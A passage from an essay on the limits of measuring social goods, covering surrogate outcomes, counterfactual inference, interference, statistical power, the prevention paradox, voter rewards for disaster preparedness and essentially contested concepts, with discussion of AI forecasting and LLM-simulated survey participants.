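People might still correct the index if they knew when surrogacy had failed, but Chen shows that serious failures can go undetected. In data from an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the surrogate index was off by about 25 per cent, and its nominal 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 7 per cent of the time. A diagnostic test detected the failure in just 11 per cent of repeated random splits of the data. The same test detected the failure in an advertising data set with 14 million users. More data can therefore reveal some of these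 errors, so they are a practical difficulty, but few social programmes will ever have 14 million participants.

Chen prefers to correct the predictions using whatever late outcomes have already arrived. People join most experiments at different times, so analysts can measure how far off the predictions were for the first to join and correct the estimate for everyone else. This works only if the early joiners resemble the later ones.

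In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) take another approach, for treatments that never stop. Unlike a reading course, which ends, a redesigned app keeps affecting its users after the early measurements, which violates the surrogacy assumption. Using 196 past experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days, based on how effects developed in similar experiments. A government would need many completed long trials to do the same, and few governments have them.

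### How far AI forecasting shortens the wait

AI could shorten the wait by predicting late outcomes more accurately from early ones, but the nine development trials give little reason to expect much from this alone. Bernard and colleagues tried methods from simple regression to machine learning, and all of them underestimated the effects. They did not find that the error depended on how accurately a model predicted outcomes in the older records. Better predictions from the same surrogates cannot reveal an effect that bypasses them. AI may help more by turning new material into surrogates, for example by reading thousands of teachers' notes for signs of the motivation that test scores miss.

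AI could also forecast a programme's effect from a description of the plan. People already do this with some success. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still quite a good guide to the real effect.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (October 2026) sets up a comparable test for language models. It turns plans that economists had registered in advance into numerical questions about treatment effects. Of 100 candidate records, 39 papers met the requirements. One requirement concerned when the results seem to have first become public, because a model may reproduce a result from its training data instead of forecasting it. Most of the studies are randomised trials, which provide credible results to compare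 the forecasts with.

A model that did well on such questions would be valuable, since a ministry could screen a hundred proposals before paying for one trial. But a model that can predict results researchers can already report may not be able to predict a programme's effects after twenty years. Most research on forecasting also concerns a different kind of question. *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal, points out that forecasters usually predict the state of the world, whereas people who want to improve it need to know what difference an action will make. Outside an experiment, nobody can score a forecast of that difference directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action.

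Past forecasts over ten years or more are surprisingly weak evidence of how accurate such forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists several reasons. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and often had little incentive to be accurate. Most of the forecasts also lack a simple baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a correct one took any skill. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* describes a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity over the next century. The tournament was among the first attempts to apply short-range forecasting methods to such distant questions, and many of the answers will not be known for decades.

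AI developers cannot train models on such distant outcomes either, since a ten-year forecast made in 2026 cannot be scored until 2036. They could ask models about old trials instead, but the published literature used to train models probably includes the results of Perry and Project STAR. Training a model only on text from before the results would avoid this, but would also leave out everything people have learned since. The cleanest test would use trials that are starting now, because their late results cannot be in any model's training data. Researchers would have to collect forecasts at the start and keep following the participants for years after the first results are in.

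## Counterfactuality: comparing what happened with what did not

Researchers who wait long enough can find out what followed a decision, but not what would have followed a different one. Suppose a teenager called Maya gets a mentor at fifteen and finishes school at eighteen. Her mentor may claim some of the credit, but Maya might have finished anyway.

Statisticians describe this problem using *potential outcomes*. Let Y(1) be Maya's result with a mentor and Y(0) her result without one, where 1 means finishing school and 0 means dropping out. The effect of mentoring on Maya is Y(1) − Y(0). Her Y(1) is 1, so the effect is 1 if she would otherwise have dropped out and 0 if she would have finished anyway. Nobody can find out which is true, because researchers can observe only one potential outcome for each person, as *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008) explains. In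 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Jerzy Neyman first used potential outcomes to analyse randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended them to studies without randomisation in 1974. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls that Neyman did not really believe in drawing statistical conclusions about causes outside randomised experiments. By that standard, statisticians could say little about the effects of most laws.

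### Averages without individuals

Suppose 1,000 teenagers apply for mentors and a lottery gives mentors to 500 of them. The two groups start out alike except for chance differences, so the results of the group without mentors indicate how the mentored group would have done without mentoring. If 70 per cent of the mentored teenagers finish school and 60 per cent of the others do, mentoring raised the completion rate by about 10 percentage points.

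The lottery doesn't show which teenagers benefited. Mentoring may have helped 10 in every 100 and made no difference to the others. Or it may have helped 40 and harmed 30, perhaps by taking up time they needed for homework, while the remaining 30 would have finished either way. In both cases, the completion rate would be 70 per cent with mentoring and 60 per cent without it.

An average can rise while most people lose. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) includes an exercise on constructing a case where the average effect is positive but fewer than half of people benefit. One answer is a scheme that raises yearly income by £10,000 for three people in ten and lowers it by £1,000 for each of the other seven, for an average gain of £2,300.

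A ministry choosing between two reading courses may need to know only their average effects, but an average is little help in judging one person's autonomy. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far chatbots moved opinion on average, but they can't show whether any one participant would have kept their old opinion if the chatbot had said nothing.

### What the figures imply without a lottery

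Now suppose there was no lottery. Half of a group of teenagers had mentors, and nobody recorded why. As before, 70 per cent of those with mentors finished school, and 60 per cent of those without. The economist Charles Manski worked out what such figures imply if researchers assume nothing about who got the treatment:

1. If everyone had had a mentor, the half who really did would contribute 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 to the completion rate. Nobody knows how the other half would have done, so they could add anything from 0 to 0.50. The rate would lie between 0.35 and 0.85.
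2. If no one had had a mentor, the half who really went without would contribute 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the other half could again add anything from 0 to 0.50. The rate would lie between 0.30 and 0.80.
3. The smallest possible average effect is therefore 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45, and the largest is 0.85 − 0.30 = +0.55.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval is always one unit wide and always includes zero. Without assumptions, researchers therefore can't tell from the data even whether a programme helped or harmed people on average. A larger sample doesn't narrow the interval, because the missing data are outcomes that never occurred. Researchers can narrow it only by making assumptions.

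| Assumption | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.45 to +0.55 |
| Mentoring harms nobody | 0 to +0.55 |
| Mentoring harms nobody, and the teenagers who had mentors would have done at least as well as the others, with or without one | 0 to +0.10 |
| A lottery decided who got a mentor | +0.10, apart from chance |

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption about who had mentors. If ambitious teenagers were more likely to find mentors, the effect is at most 10 points. But if schools gave mentors to struggling pupils, who would have done no better than the others with or without a mentor, the effect is between 10 and 55 points (still assuming that mentoring harms nobody). The completion rates are the same in both cases, so to tell whether 10 points is too high or too low, researchers need to know how teenagers came to have mentors.

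### One society, whose members affect one another

A lottery works because there are many teenagers to compare. If a country gives every pupil an AI tutor in the same year, there is only one country to observe and no control group. Choosing some pupils at random to go without would provide a comparison, but those pupils could still be affected, because pupils talk to one another and teachers may change their lessons for the whole class.

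One person's treatment can affect another person's outcome, which statisticians call *interference*. The usual method assumes there is none, so each person has only two potential outcomes. As *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out, once anyone's treatment can affect anyone else, each of N people has 2<sup>N</sup> potential outcomes, one for every way of dividing the group into treated and untreated. Each pupil in a class of 20 would have more than a million.

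Interference can be larger than the direct effect. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment in which Facebook users saw messages encouraging them to vote in the 2010 US congressional election. The messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and another 280,000 voted because their friends had received one. Researchers who looked only at the recipients would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra voters.

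One remedy is to randomise whole towns instead of individuals. This helps if people mostly influence others in the same town. But it requires many towns, and national media and world markets reach all of them.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an otherwise excellent experiment that had the same problem. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the US presidential election. They paid the control group $25 to stay away for one week. Leaving either platform reduced political participation, mainly online activities such as posting about politics and signing petitions. People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news. The effects on turnout, confidence in the election and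 hostility between supporters of the two parties were close to zero.

Even a result close to zero can matter. The estimated fall in party hostility after leaving Facebook was 0.031 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. But this hostility has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year in the United States since 1978, so the estimated fall equals about a year and a half of national growth.

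A more serious limitation is that both groups lived in a country where Facebook existed. If Facebook had made political life more hostile for everyone, for example by changing how newspapers covered politics, the people who left would have felt this too, and the difference between the groups would not include it. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing a platform entirely could have broader effects on how people get information and what the media cover. The political argument about social media is mostly about the effects of everyone having it, which an experiment on individuals leaving for a few weeks does not measure.

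The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a student would want $40 to give up an app for a month while her friends kept using it, because she would miss their jokes and invitations. But she would pay $15 for everyone at her university to give it up together. The app is then worth $40 to her if the alternative is leaving alone, but it makes her $15 worse off than she would be if nobody at her university used it.

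*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern among American college students in experiments with real incentives. TikTok and Instagram benefited the students by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given. When the researchers also counted the harm that a platform does to people who don't use it, the overall benefit became a loss. They call such a platform a trap because its active users would prefer it not to exist. In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues compare social media with luxury brands, which can lower the status of people who don't own them.

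None of these students is making a mistake by staying. A company could accurately measure a positive benefit to each user and still be making its users worse off as a group. Bursztyn and colleagues could detect this gap because they asked students about everyone leaving, which supports the hope that people can find and correct such gaps. Their evidence is weaker on how students' lives would go without these platforms, because few students have ever lived on a campus without them. Deactivation experiments don't resolve this, because they measure the effect of leaving while others stay. Across several such experiments, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* estimates that leaving Facebook raises wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations.

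### Building a comparison from other places

When only one country or region changes its policy, researchers can sometimes build a substitute control group from others. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced this method, *synthetic control*, in a study of the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. They compared the region's economy with a weighted mix of other Spanish regions.

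Suppose a country bans social media for children, and two years later its teenagers rate their lives at 7.0 out of 10 on average. No single neighbour resembles it closely, but for ten years before the ban, a mix of 60 per cent country A and 40 per cent country B had almost the same ratings. Teenagers in A now average 6.5 and those in B average 7.0, so the mix scores 0.6 × 6.5 + 0.4 × 7.0 = 6.7. The estimated effect of the ban is 0.3 points.

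To see whether chance could explain a gap of 0.3, the researchers repeat the calculation for countries that had no ban. If several of them show gaps just as large, the result is weak evidence that the ban had an effect. With 20 countries in all, the country with the ban would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap even if the ban had done nothing.

Synthetic control assumes that, without the policy, the country that adopted it would have kept moving together with the countries in the mix. A recession in A could break that link, and a break becomes more likely the longer the researchers wait, so the method is least reliable for effects that come late. Interference is also a problem. If teenagers in A use social media less because their friends across the border have left it, A no longer shows what happens without the policy. AI could search through thousands of possible mixes, but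 a search that wide will also find some that matched the past by luck.

The method also requires some places that the change did not reach. It might work for a policy that only one country adopts, but smartphones reached nearly every rich country within a few years, and AI assistants are spreading even faster. The method also can't help if nobody measured the good before the change.

### Why more data would not be enough

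These are difficulties with particular methods, and a better method might seem likely to overcome them. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that there is a limit which no method can remove by using more data. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three layers:

- *Seeing*: what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
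- *Doing*: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away?
- *Imagining*: my headache went away after I took an aspirin, but was it the aspirin that stopped it?

Observational data belong to the first layer and experimental data to the second. The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every possible system of causes, complete information about one layer leaves questions about higher layers unanswered. Here "almost every" means that exceptions exist, but a system picked at random has zero probability of being one. Observational data alone therefore almost never settle what an action would do or what would have happened otherwise, and more computing power doesn't help.

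Even perfect experiments do not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who recovered after taking a drug would have recovered without it. An example in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) can be recast as a medical trial. Half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone with some unrecorded trait, which half of the population has, and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, although in the second, taking the drug changes the outcome for every patient. Ibeling and Icard prove that no statistical test could verify any assumption strong enough to let researchers draw counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general.

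The theorem supports treating counterfactuality as a built-in difficulty, but it matters less for some decisions than for others. A government deciding whether to expand a mentoring scheme faces a second-layer question, which it can answer by allocating places by lottery. Researchers can also use knowledge from outside the data. Bareinboim and colleagues set out rules for deciding whether observational data are sufficient once someone has specified which factors influence which others. Where scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can simulate what would have happened.

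### Simulating the people who were not there

No one can write down the mechanisms of a society. But language models learn from an enormous record of what people have said and done, including the results of many experiments, so they are not restricted to Pearl's first layer. Some researchers hope to use them to simulate people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes proposals to simulate groups that are hard to reach and even people's attitudes in the past or future. If this worked, a ministry could simulate the same society with and without a policy.

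In the best-known attempt, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The simulations matched 69 per cent of people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the simulations were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people. Four of five social science experiments replicated with the human participants, and the same four replicated with the simulations.

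The sizes of those effects were much less accurate. One experiment had an effect of 0.33 standard deviations among the real participants and 2.97 among the simulated ones. In a revised version of the study, Park and colleagues used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and gave it people's survey answers as well as their interviews. The typical effect was still 4.9 times too large, compared with 8.2 times when the model was given only people's demographic details. In games involving money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone makes the average choice.

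Simulations have done worse in tests on new material. A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person. An earlier project built twins of about 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins predicted answers to held-back questions 88 per cent as accurately as the people's own repeated answers did. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then invited the same people to take part in new studies and gave those studies to their twins. The twins' responses largely failed to match the people's.

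Hullman and colleagues review larger comparisons. Across 70 survey experiments, simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.85. In another set of 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of effects that were not significant among humans. If a single model had both rates, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence of a significant human one. Models may also have seen the published studies during training, and few researchers check for this.

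High accuracy on individual answers does not guarantee a correct estimate of an effect. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how much people with a mentor trust their teachers and slightly underestimates it for people without one. Each prediction may be close, but the errors add up in the difference between the two groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which predictions were 90 per cent accurate, but intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

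Researchers can correct for such errors with a sample of real people. Suppose 60 per cent of 10,000 simulated citizens support a policy. The researchers also question 500 real citizens and find that 50 per cent support it, while simulations of the same 500 predict 58 per cent. The simulations overestimate support by 8 percentage points, so the researchers lower their estimate from 60 to 52 per cent. Hullman and colleagues call this *statistical calibration* and consider it a much sounder basis for testing hypotheses than treating simulated people as interchangeable with real ones. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) applies a similar idea to 12 comparisons between two groups, and examines whether digital twins can restore the precision a study loses when some participants never respond.

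That role is useful but modest, and it depends on having real people in both conditions. Researchers cannot question 500 citizens of an imagined country that never adopted social media, so they cannot calculate the correction. Larger simulations don't solve this. *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million artificial personas for simulating whole societies, but if the underlying model exaggerates an effect, averaging over more personas only makes the exaggerated estimate more precise. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) stresses that researchers must establish that simulated people correspond to real ones before making claims about people. They cannot do that for a society that never existed.

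AI can still suggest which experiments are worth running, and it can make real comparisons cheaper. Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer whose transcripts, in pilot tests, were as useful for prediction as those of trained human interviewers. They paid each participant $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. A government introducing AI tutors could start in randomly chosen towns and use similar interviews to compare pupils there with pupils elsewhere. It would have to keep the other towns waiting until the effects had time to appear, because giving every town the tutors would leave no control group.

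## Diffuseness and averted harms

Even with a control group, researchers can miss an effect that is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Suppose AI tutors make pupils slightly less willing to ask a classmate for help. Some pupils ask constantly and others never do, so two randomly chosen groups will differ a little even if neither has a tutor. Researchers need groups large enough for these chance differences to average out.

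*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, δ the effect, and n the number of people in each of two groups. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is its typical size when only chance is at work. To reach 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times as large as the standard error. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) for n gives n ≈ 16(σ/δ)². Because of the square, an effect one-tenth the size needs a hundred times as many people:

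| Effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 16 million |

A harm too small for any ordinary study to detect can still be large in total. Suppose a country's 50 million adults rate their lives from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a redesigned app lowers everyone's rating by 0.002 points. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.028 points, fourteen times the effect. But the total loss would be 100,000 points, as much as if 50,000 people had each dropped from 7 to 5.

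Some people will doubt that millions of imperceptible losses are as bad as 50,000 serious ones. That doubt doesn't apply to the trace pollutant described earlier, because each of the 50 people it kills every year loses as much as if they had all died in one explosion.

### Eight billion mice and 25 advertising campaigns

The number of subjects needed to detect an effect grows quickly as the effect shrinks. Weinberg's *Science and Trans-Science* cites high-dose experiments in which 30 roentgens of X-rays (about 30,000 millirems) doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit that regulators then accepted, raises the rate by 0.5 per cent. Detecting that increase would take eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent. The geneticist William Russell used just over 2 million mice in his radiation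 studies, and a writer for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, doubts that anyone will approach that scale again.

A stronger dose makes the effect easier to detect. Weinberg calculated that a dose about thirty times larger would need only about 10 million mice, roughly 800 times fewer. But scientists would then have to estimate the effect of the small dose from the effect of the large one, and their estimate would depend mostly on the curve they chose to relate dose to effect. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the effect might grow with the square of the dose, in which case the increase at 150 millirems would be 200 times smaller than half of one per cent. He also pointed out that no finite experiment can prove an exposure completely harmless.

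Advertisers can recruit far more subjects than geneticists, and they have money at stake. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on campaigns. Most involved more than a million customers.

In a typical retail campaign, the advertisements cost 14 cents per customer, and the retailer kept half of each dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25 per cent return, the campaign had to raise average sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales were $7, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. By the formula above, the retailer needs about 730,000 people in each group to find out whether such a campaign had any effect. Finding out whether it made money takes about 18 million people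 in each group, because a campaign that breaks even raises sales by 28 cents, which is only 7 cents less.

Only 10 of the 25 experiments were powerful enough to show reliably whether the advertisements had any effect. Three could distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even, but none could do so for a 10 per cent return. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide.

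Firms that can't tell what works have little reason to change what they do. Lewis and Rao found that otherwise similar firms in the same industry spent vastly different amounts on advertising, which they attributed to the lack of feedback. A post on the World Bank's blog describes the same problem in judging government support for businesses, where even a sizeable effect is small compared with the swings in a firm's sales and profits. The post suggests that this difficulty may be why many firms never adopt good management practices.

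### What AI and linked records add

Linked records make very large samples affordable. A statistical office that can link tax, school and hospital data can follow millions of people without surveying them. Chetty's team used a similar method to follow the pupils of Project STAR into adulthood. AI can add outcomes that used to be too expensive to record. A language model could read every school report in a country for signs of confidence, which would take human readers decades.

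AI could also reduce the noise by predicting part of each person's outcome from their past, which leaves less variance unexplained. A model that accounts for a share R² of the variance reduces the required sample to 1 − R² of its former size. Lewis and Rao used customers' past purchases in this way, which removed at most 40 per cent of the variance. Removing half would only be equivalent to doubling the sample. Making an estimate ten times as precise would require a model that accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, and people's lives are too unpredictable for that.

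Larger samples do not reduce *bias*, an error that pushes every estimate in the same direction. Suppose an app lowers wellbeing by 0.001 standard deviations, but its unhappiest users are also the most likely to stop answering surveys, which makes the remaining users look 0.005 standard deviations happier. A study with 16 million people in each group would show a gain of 0.004, give or take 0.0007, so the harm would look like a precisely measured benefit. Using AI to score essays for confidence can also introduce bias. If tutored pupils write more fluently, a model may score their fluency as confidence, and scoring more essays will not correct the error.

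Without random assignment, the bias can be far larger than the effect. Lewis and Rao consider an advertisement that pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. Advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. If viewers were 10 percentage points more likely than other people to buy anyway, that difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect.

Weinberg's later essay *Science and Its Limits* describes a case where bias matters more than chance. It cites an estimate that a large reactor accident could cause 10,000 extra deaths over 30 years among 10 million slightly exposed people. If 1 million of them would have died of the same diseases anyway, chance would typically move that number by about 1,000, a tenth of the accident's effect. But to detect the effect, researchers would have to know the expected number of deaths to within 1 per cent, and a small difference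 in smoking between the exposed region and its neighbours could hide it.

Population size also limits how small an effect people can detect. If a country of 6 million assigned half its population to each group, it could reliably detect effects down to about 0.0023 standard deviations. For smaller effects, even an observer with every record in the country couldn't tell the harm from chance. Diffuseness is therefore a practical difficulty only for effects above a certain size. Below that size, the difficulty is built in unless people can combine data from several countries or work out the effect from its causes.

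Testing many small changes together can reveal harm without more people or better predictions. Suppose a company makes 100 changes to its app in a year, each of which lowers wellbeing by 0.001 standard deviations. Testing each change separately would take 16 million people per group. But if the company keeps a random group of users on the old version all year, the combined effect is 0.1 standard deviations, and 1,600 people per group are enough. The comparison would show that the changes together lowered wellbeing, but not which ones were responsible.

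Few companies have a commercial reason to run a study large enough to detect small effects on their users' wellbeing. A platform records every user's clicks and viewing time at almost no cost, so it can detect and keep changes that raise them very slightly. Data on wellbeing has to come from people who agree to answer questions. The same change could therefore measurably benefit the company while doing equally large harm to its users that nobody measures.

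### Large benefits that hardly anyone feels

Small benefits are just as easy to miss. A preventive measure can bring a large benefit to the community while offering little to each person who takes part. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose developed this idea, now called the *prevention paradox*, from research on heart disease in work that includes *Strategy of prevention* (1981).

In a hypothetical city of a million people, 50,000 have a 4 per cent risk of dying from heart disease over ten years, and the other 950,000 have a 0.5 per cent risk. The high-risk group will have 2,000 deaths and everyone else 4,750, so most deaths occur among people a doctor would call low-risk. A drug that cuts the high-risk group's risk by a quarter saves 500 lives. Putting less salt in bread might cut everyone's risk by only a tenth, but that would save 675. Each low-risk person would eat blander bread for ten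 years for a 1 in 2,000 chance of avoiding death from heart disease.

Medicines can follow the same pattern. *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*, in the newsletter Trust the Evidence, cites an analysis in which 138 people without heart disease had to take statins, which lower cholesterol, for five years to prevent one death. The pills made no difference to whether the other 137 survived those years. A free online course from NextGenU teaches that such odds may weaken the public's motivation to take part.

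Patients and family doctors could not notice a benefit of this size, but researchers could detect it in a trial. If 5 per cent of untreated people die within five years, the formula gives about 14,500 people in each group. Rose's paradox is therefore a problem of diffuseness that researchers can often overcome, though people who know the average benefit may still feel that a one in 2,000 chance of benefiting is not worth the trouble.

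### Success that removes the evidence

Outside medicine, the paradox usually means that successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. *The paradox of prevention*, an Australian essay, says of prevention that "it succeeds when nothing happens", and gives the example of an imagined television series that invites viewers to tune in next week to see whether Betty's blood pressure is still down.

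In this popular sense, the benefit is both diffuse and counterfactual. It is spread so thinly that nobody notices it in their own life, and it consists of harms that didn't occur, so there are no cases to count. A trial can still show the average benefit, as with statins, but only while some people lack the protection.

A quiet period is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Science and Its Limits* notes that the world's main type of nuclear reactor had run for about 1,500 reactor-years without a core melting since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the true risk had been one melt per 1,000 reactor-years, there would still have been a 22 per cent chance of going that long without one. Likewise, a town with a 1 per cent yearly risk of a major flood has a 74 per cent chance of going 30 years without one, so after 30 years without a flood, residents who have paid for a levee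 have learned almost nothing about whether it works.

The best-known example is the repair of computers before the year 2000. Many older programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger, because places that had done much less also escaped serious trouble. Defenders replied that those places relied less on old computers and often used software that others had already repaired. Neither side could observe what would have happened if nobody had made the repairs.

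In this case, the effect of the repairs can be partly measured. Programmers can keep an unrepaired copy of a program, set its clock forward and see whether it fails. Doctors can't make this comparison for a single patient. Such tests can show how many faults the repairs removed from each system, but not what would have happened if thousands of faults had struck banks, airlines and power companies on the same morning, or how quickly people would have fixed them. The dispute over whether the money was well spent is mostly about that larger question.

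Vaccination fits both senses of the paradox. A University of Pittsburgh lecture gives immunisation and seat belts as examples of Rose's version. Also, once a vaccine has nearly eliminated measles, parents may never see a case, but they still see sore arms and fevers after the injection. Vaccination protects unvaccinated children too, because a child whose classmates are all vaccinated is unlikely to be exposed to the virus. A comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated children in such a school would therefore show almost no benefit from the vaccine.

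Even so, researchers know a great deal about what vaccines do. They can run trials before a vaccine reaches everyone, they understand how infections spread, and they can see diseases return where vaccination rates fall. Successful vaccination mainly removes the evidence that people would otherwise see in daily life. This matters in a democracy because governments need public support to keep paying for prevention.

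### Do voters reward preparedness?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this on American voters. They sorted federal spending in each county into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared both kinds of spending with the vote share of the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself across elections and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican doesn't distort the result.

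Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. There was no detectable reward for preparedness spending. This result is informative because the 95 per cent confidence interval excludes a reward even a fifth as large as the estimated reward for relief.

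Government spending was largely consistent with these incentives. In the three years before the 1988 election, the federal government spent 28 cents on disaster preparedness for every dollar it spent on relief. Before the 2004 election it spent 5 cents, even counting fire department grants aimed mostly at terrorism.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, about $7 of it within one election cycle. The estimate is itself a claim about floods that didn't happen, inferred from differences between counties, and its standard error implies a range of about $3 to $27. It is also an average over past projects, and the next project may be less valuable if governments chose the most urgent ones first.

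Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals. They gave no detectable reward for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though anyone can see a cleared street. Preparedness may therefore go unrewarded largely because it benefits everyone together. The researchers list voters' inability to see averted damage among several possible explanations, but their evidence fits it less well. The data can't properly separate the two explanations, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals.

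Delay seems to matter less, since voters ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term just as they ignored longer ones. A visible disaster can change their priorities, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The questions differed slightly between the two surveys, so the true fall was probably smaller.

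Later researchers have challenged the idea that voters are short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, built a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives and voters don't. In the model, fully rational voters re-elect most incumbents even though they are certain that these incumbents spend too little on prevention. So if voters fail to reward prevention, that alone does not show that they are irrational.

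The most direct challenge is *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024), which points out that election results don't measure what people want. In its national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and favoured hypothetical candidates who had spent money on prevention. Some brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it.

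The same survey answers can look like support for preparedness or opposition to it, depending on the comparison. In an earlier survey by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, the median respondent gave 48 per cent of an imaginary $100 million to preparedness and the rest to relief. Bechtel and Mannino set out to explain mass opposition to preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues read the result as support, because 48 per cent is far more than the share the United States spends on preparedness.

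A survey that describes a candidate's record on prevention gives people information that most voters never get. Both findings can therefore be true, because voters may value prevention but fail to reward it when they don't know who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation. They also note that ballot measures on disaster prevention, where voters can read the proposal on the ballot, pass as often as other measures. Politicians may be misinformed too. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

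If missing information is the main problem, better forecasting could help. After a storm, engineers could run a flood model with and without the levee, and the town could publish a map of the streets that would have flooded without it. Where the physics is well understood, such a map could be fairly accurate. But the officials who paid for the levee would have a reason to choose the model that showed the worst flood, and residents would have no easy way to check it.

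## Contestedness: disagreement about what the good is

People would still disagree about what the good is even if researchers overcame every difficulty described so far. Suppose researchers knew everything that had happened to the people of a town over forty years, and even what would have happened under a different mayor. One resident might still say that life there has got better, because people suffer less, while her neighbour might say it hasn't, because fewer people do anything they are proud of.

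The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of such disputes. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagines a championship in a game like skittles. Every team bowls, but one relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. There are no points and no referees. The champions are whichever team plays the game best, and each team's supporters insist that theirs does. Gallie sets five conditions for an *essentially contested concept*:

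1. It expresses approval. Calling a team the champions, or a picture a work of art, is a form of praise.
2. The achievement it praises has several parts. Nobody can bowl with speed alone.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance without talking nonsense.
4. The achievement can take new forms as circumstances change, and nobody can predict them.
5. Each side knows that others use the concept differently, has some sense of their reasons, and defends its own use against theirs.

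His real examples are art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. One view of social justice, for instance, is that people should get what they merit, and another is that everyone who cooperates should have what they need for a worthwhile life.

Most disputes about how to apply a word are easier to resolve. Two people may argue over whether an artist used oils or tempera, but they mean the same thing by "oils", so a chemist can tell them who is right. An *ambiguous* word has separate meanings, and the argument ends once the speakers notice. For example, one person may say that Georgia has about eleven million people and another that it has fewer than four million, because one means the American state and the other means the country.

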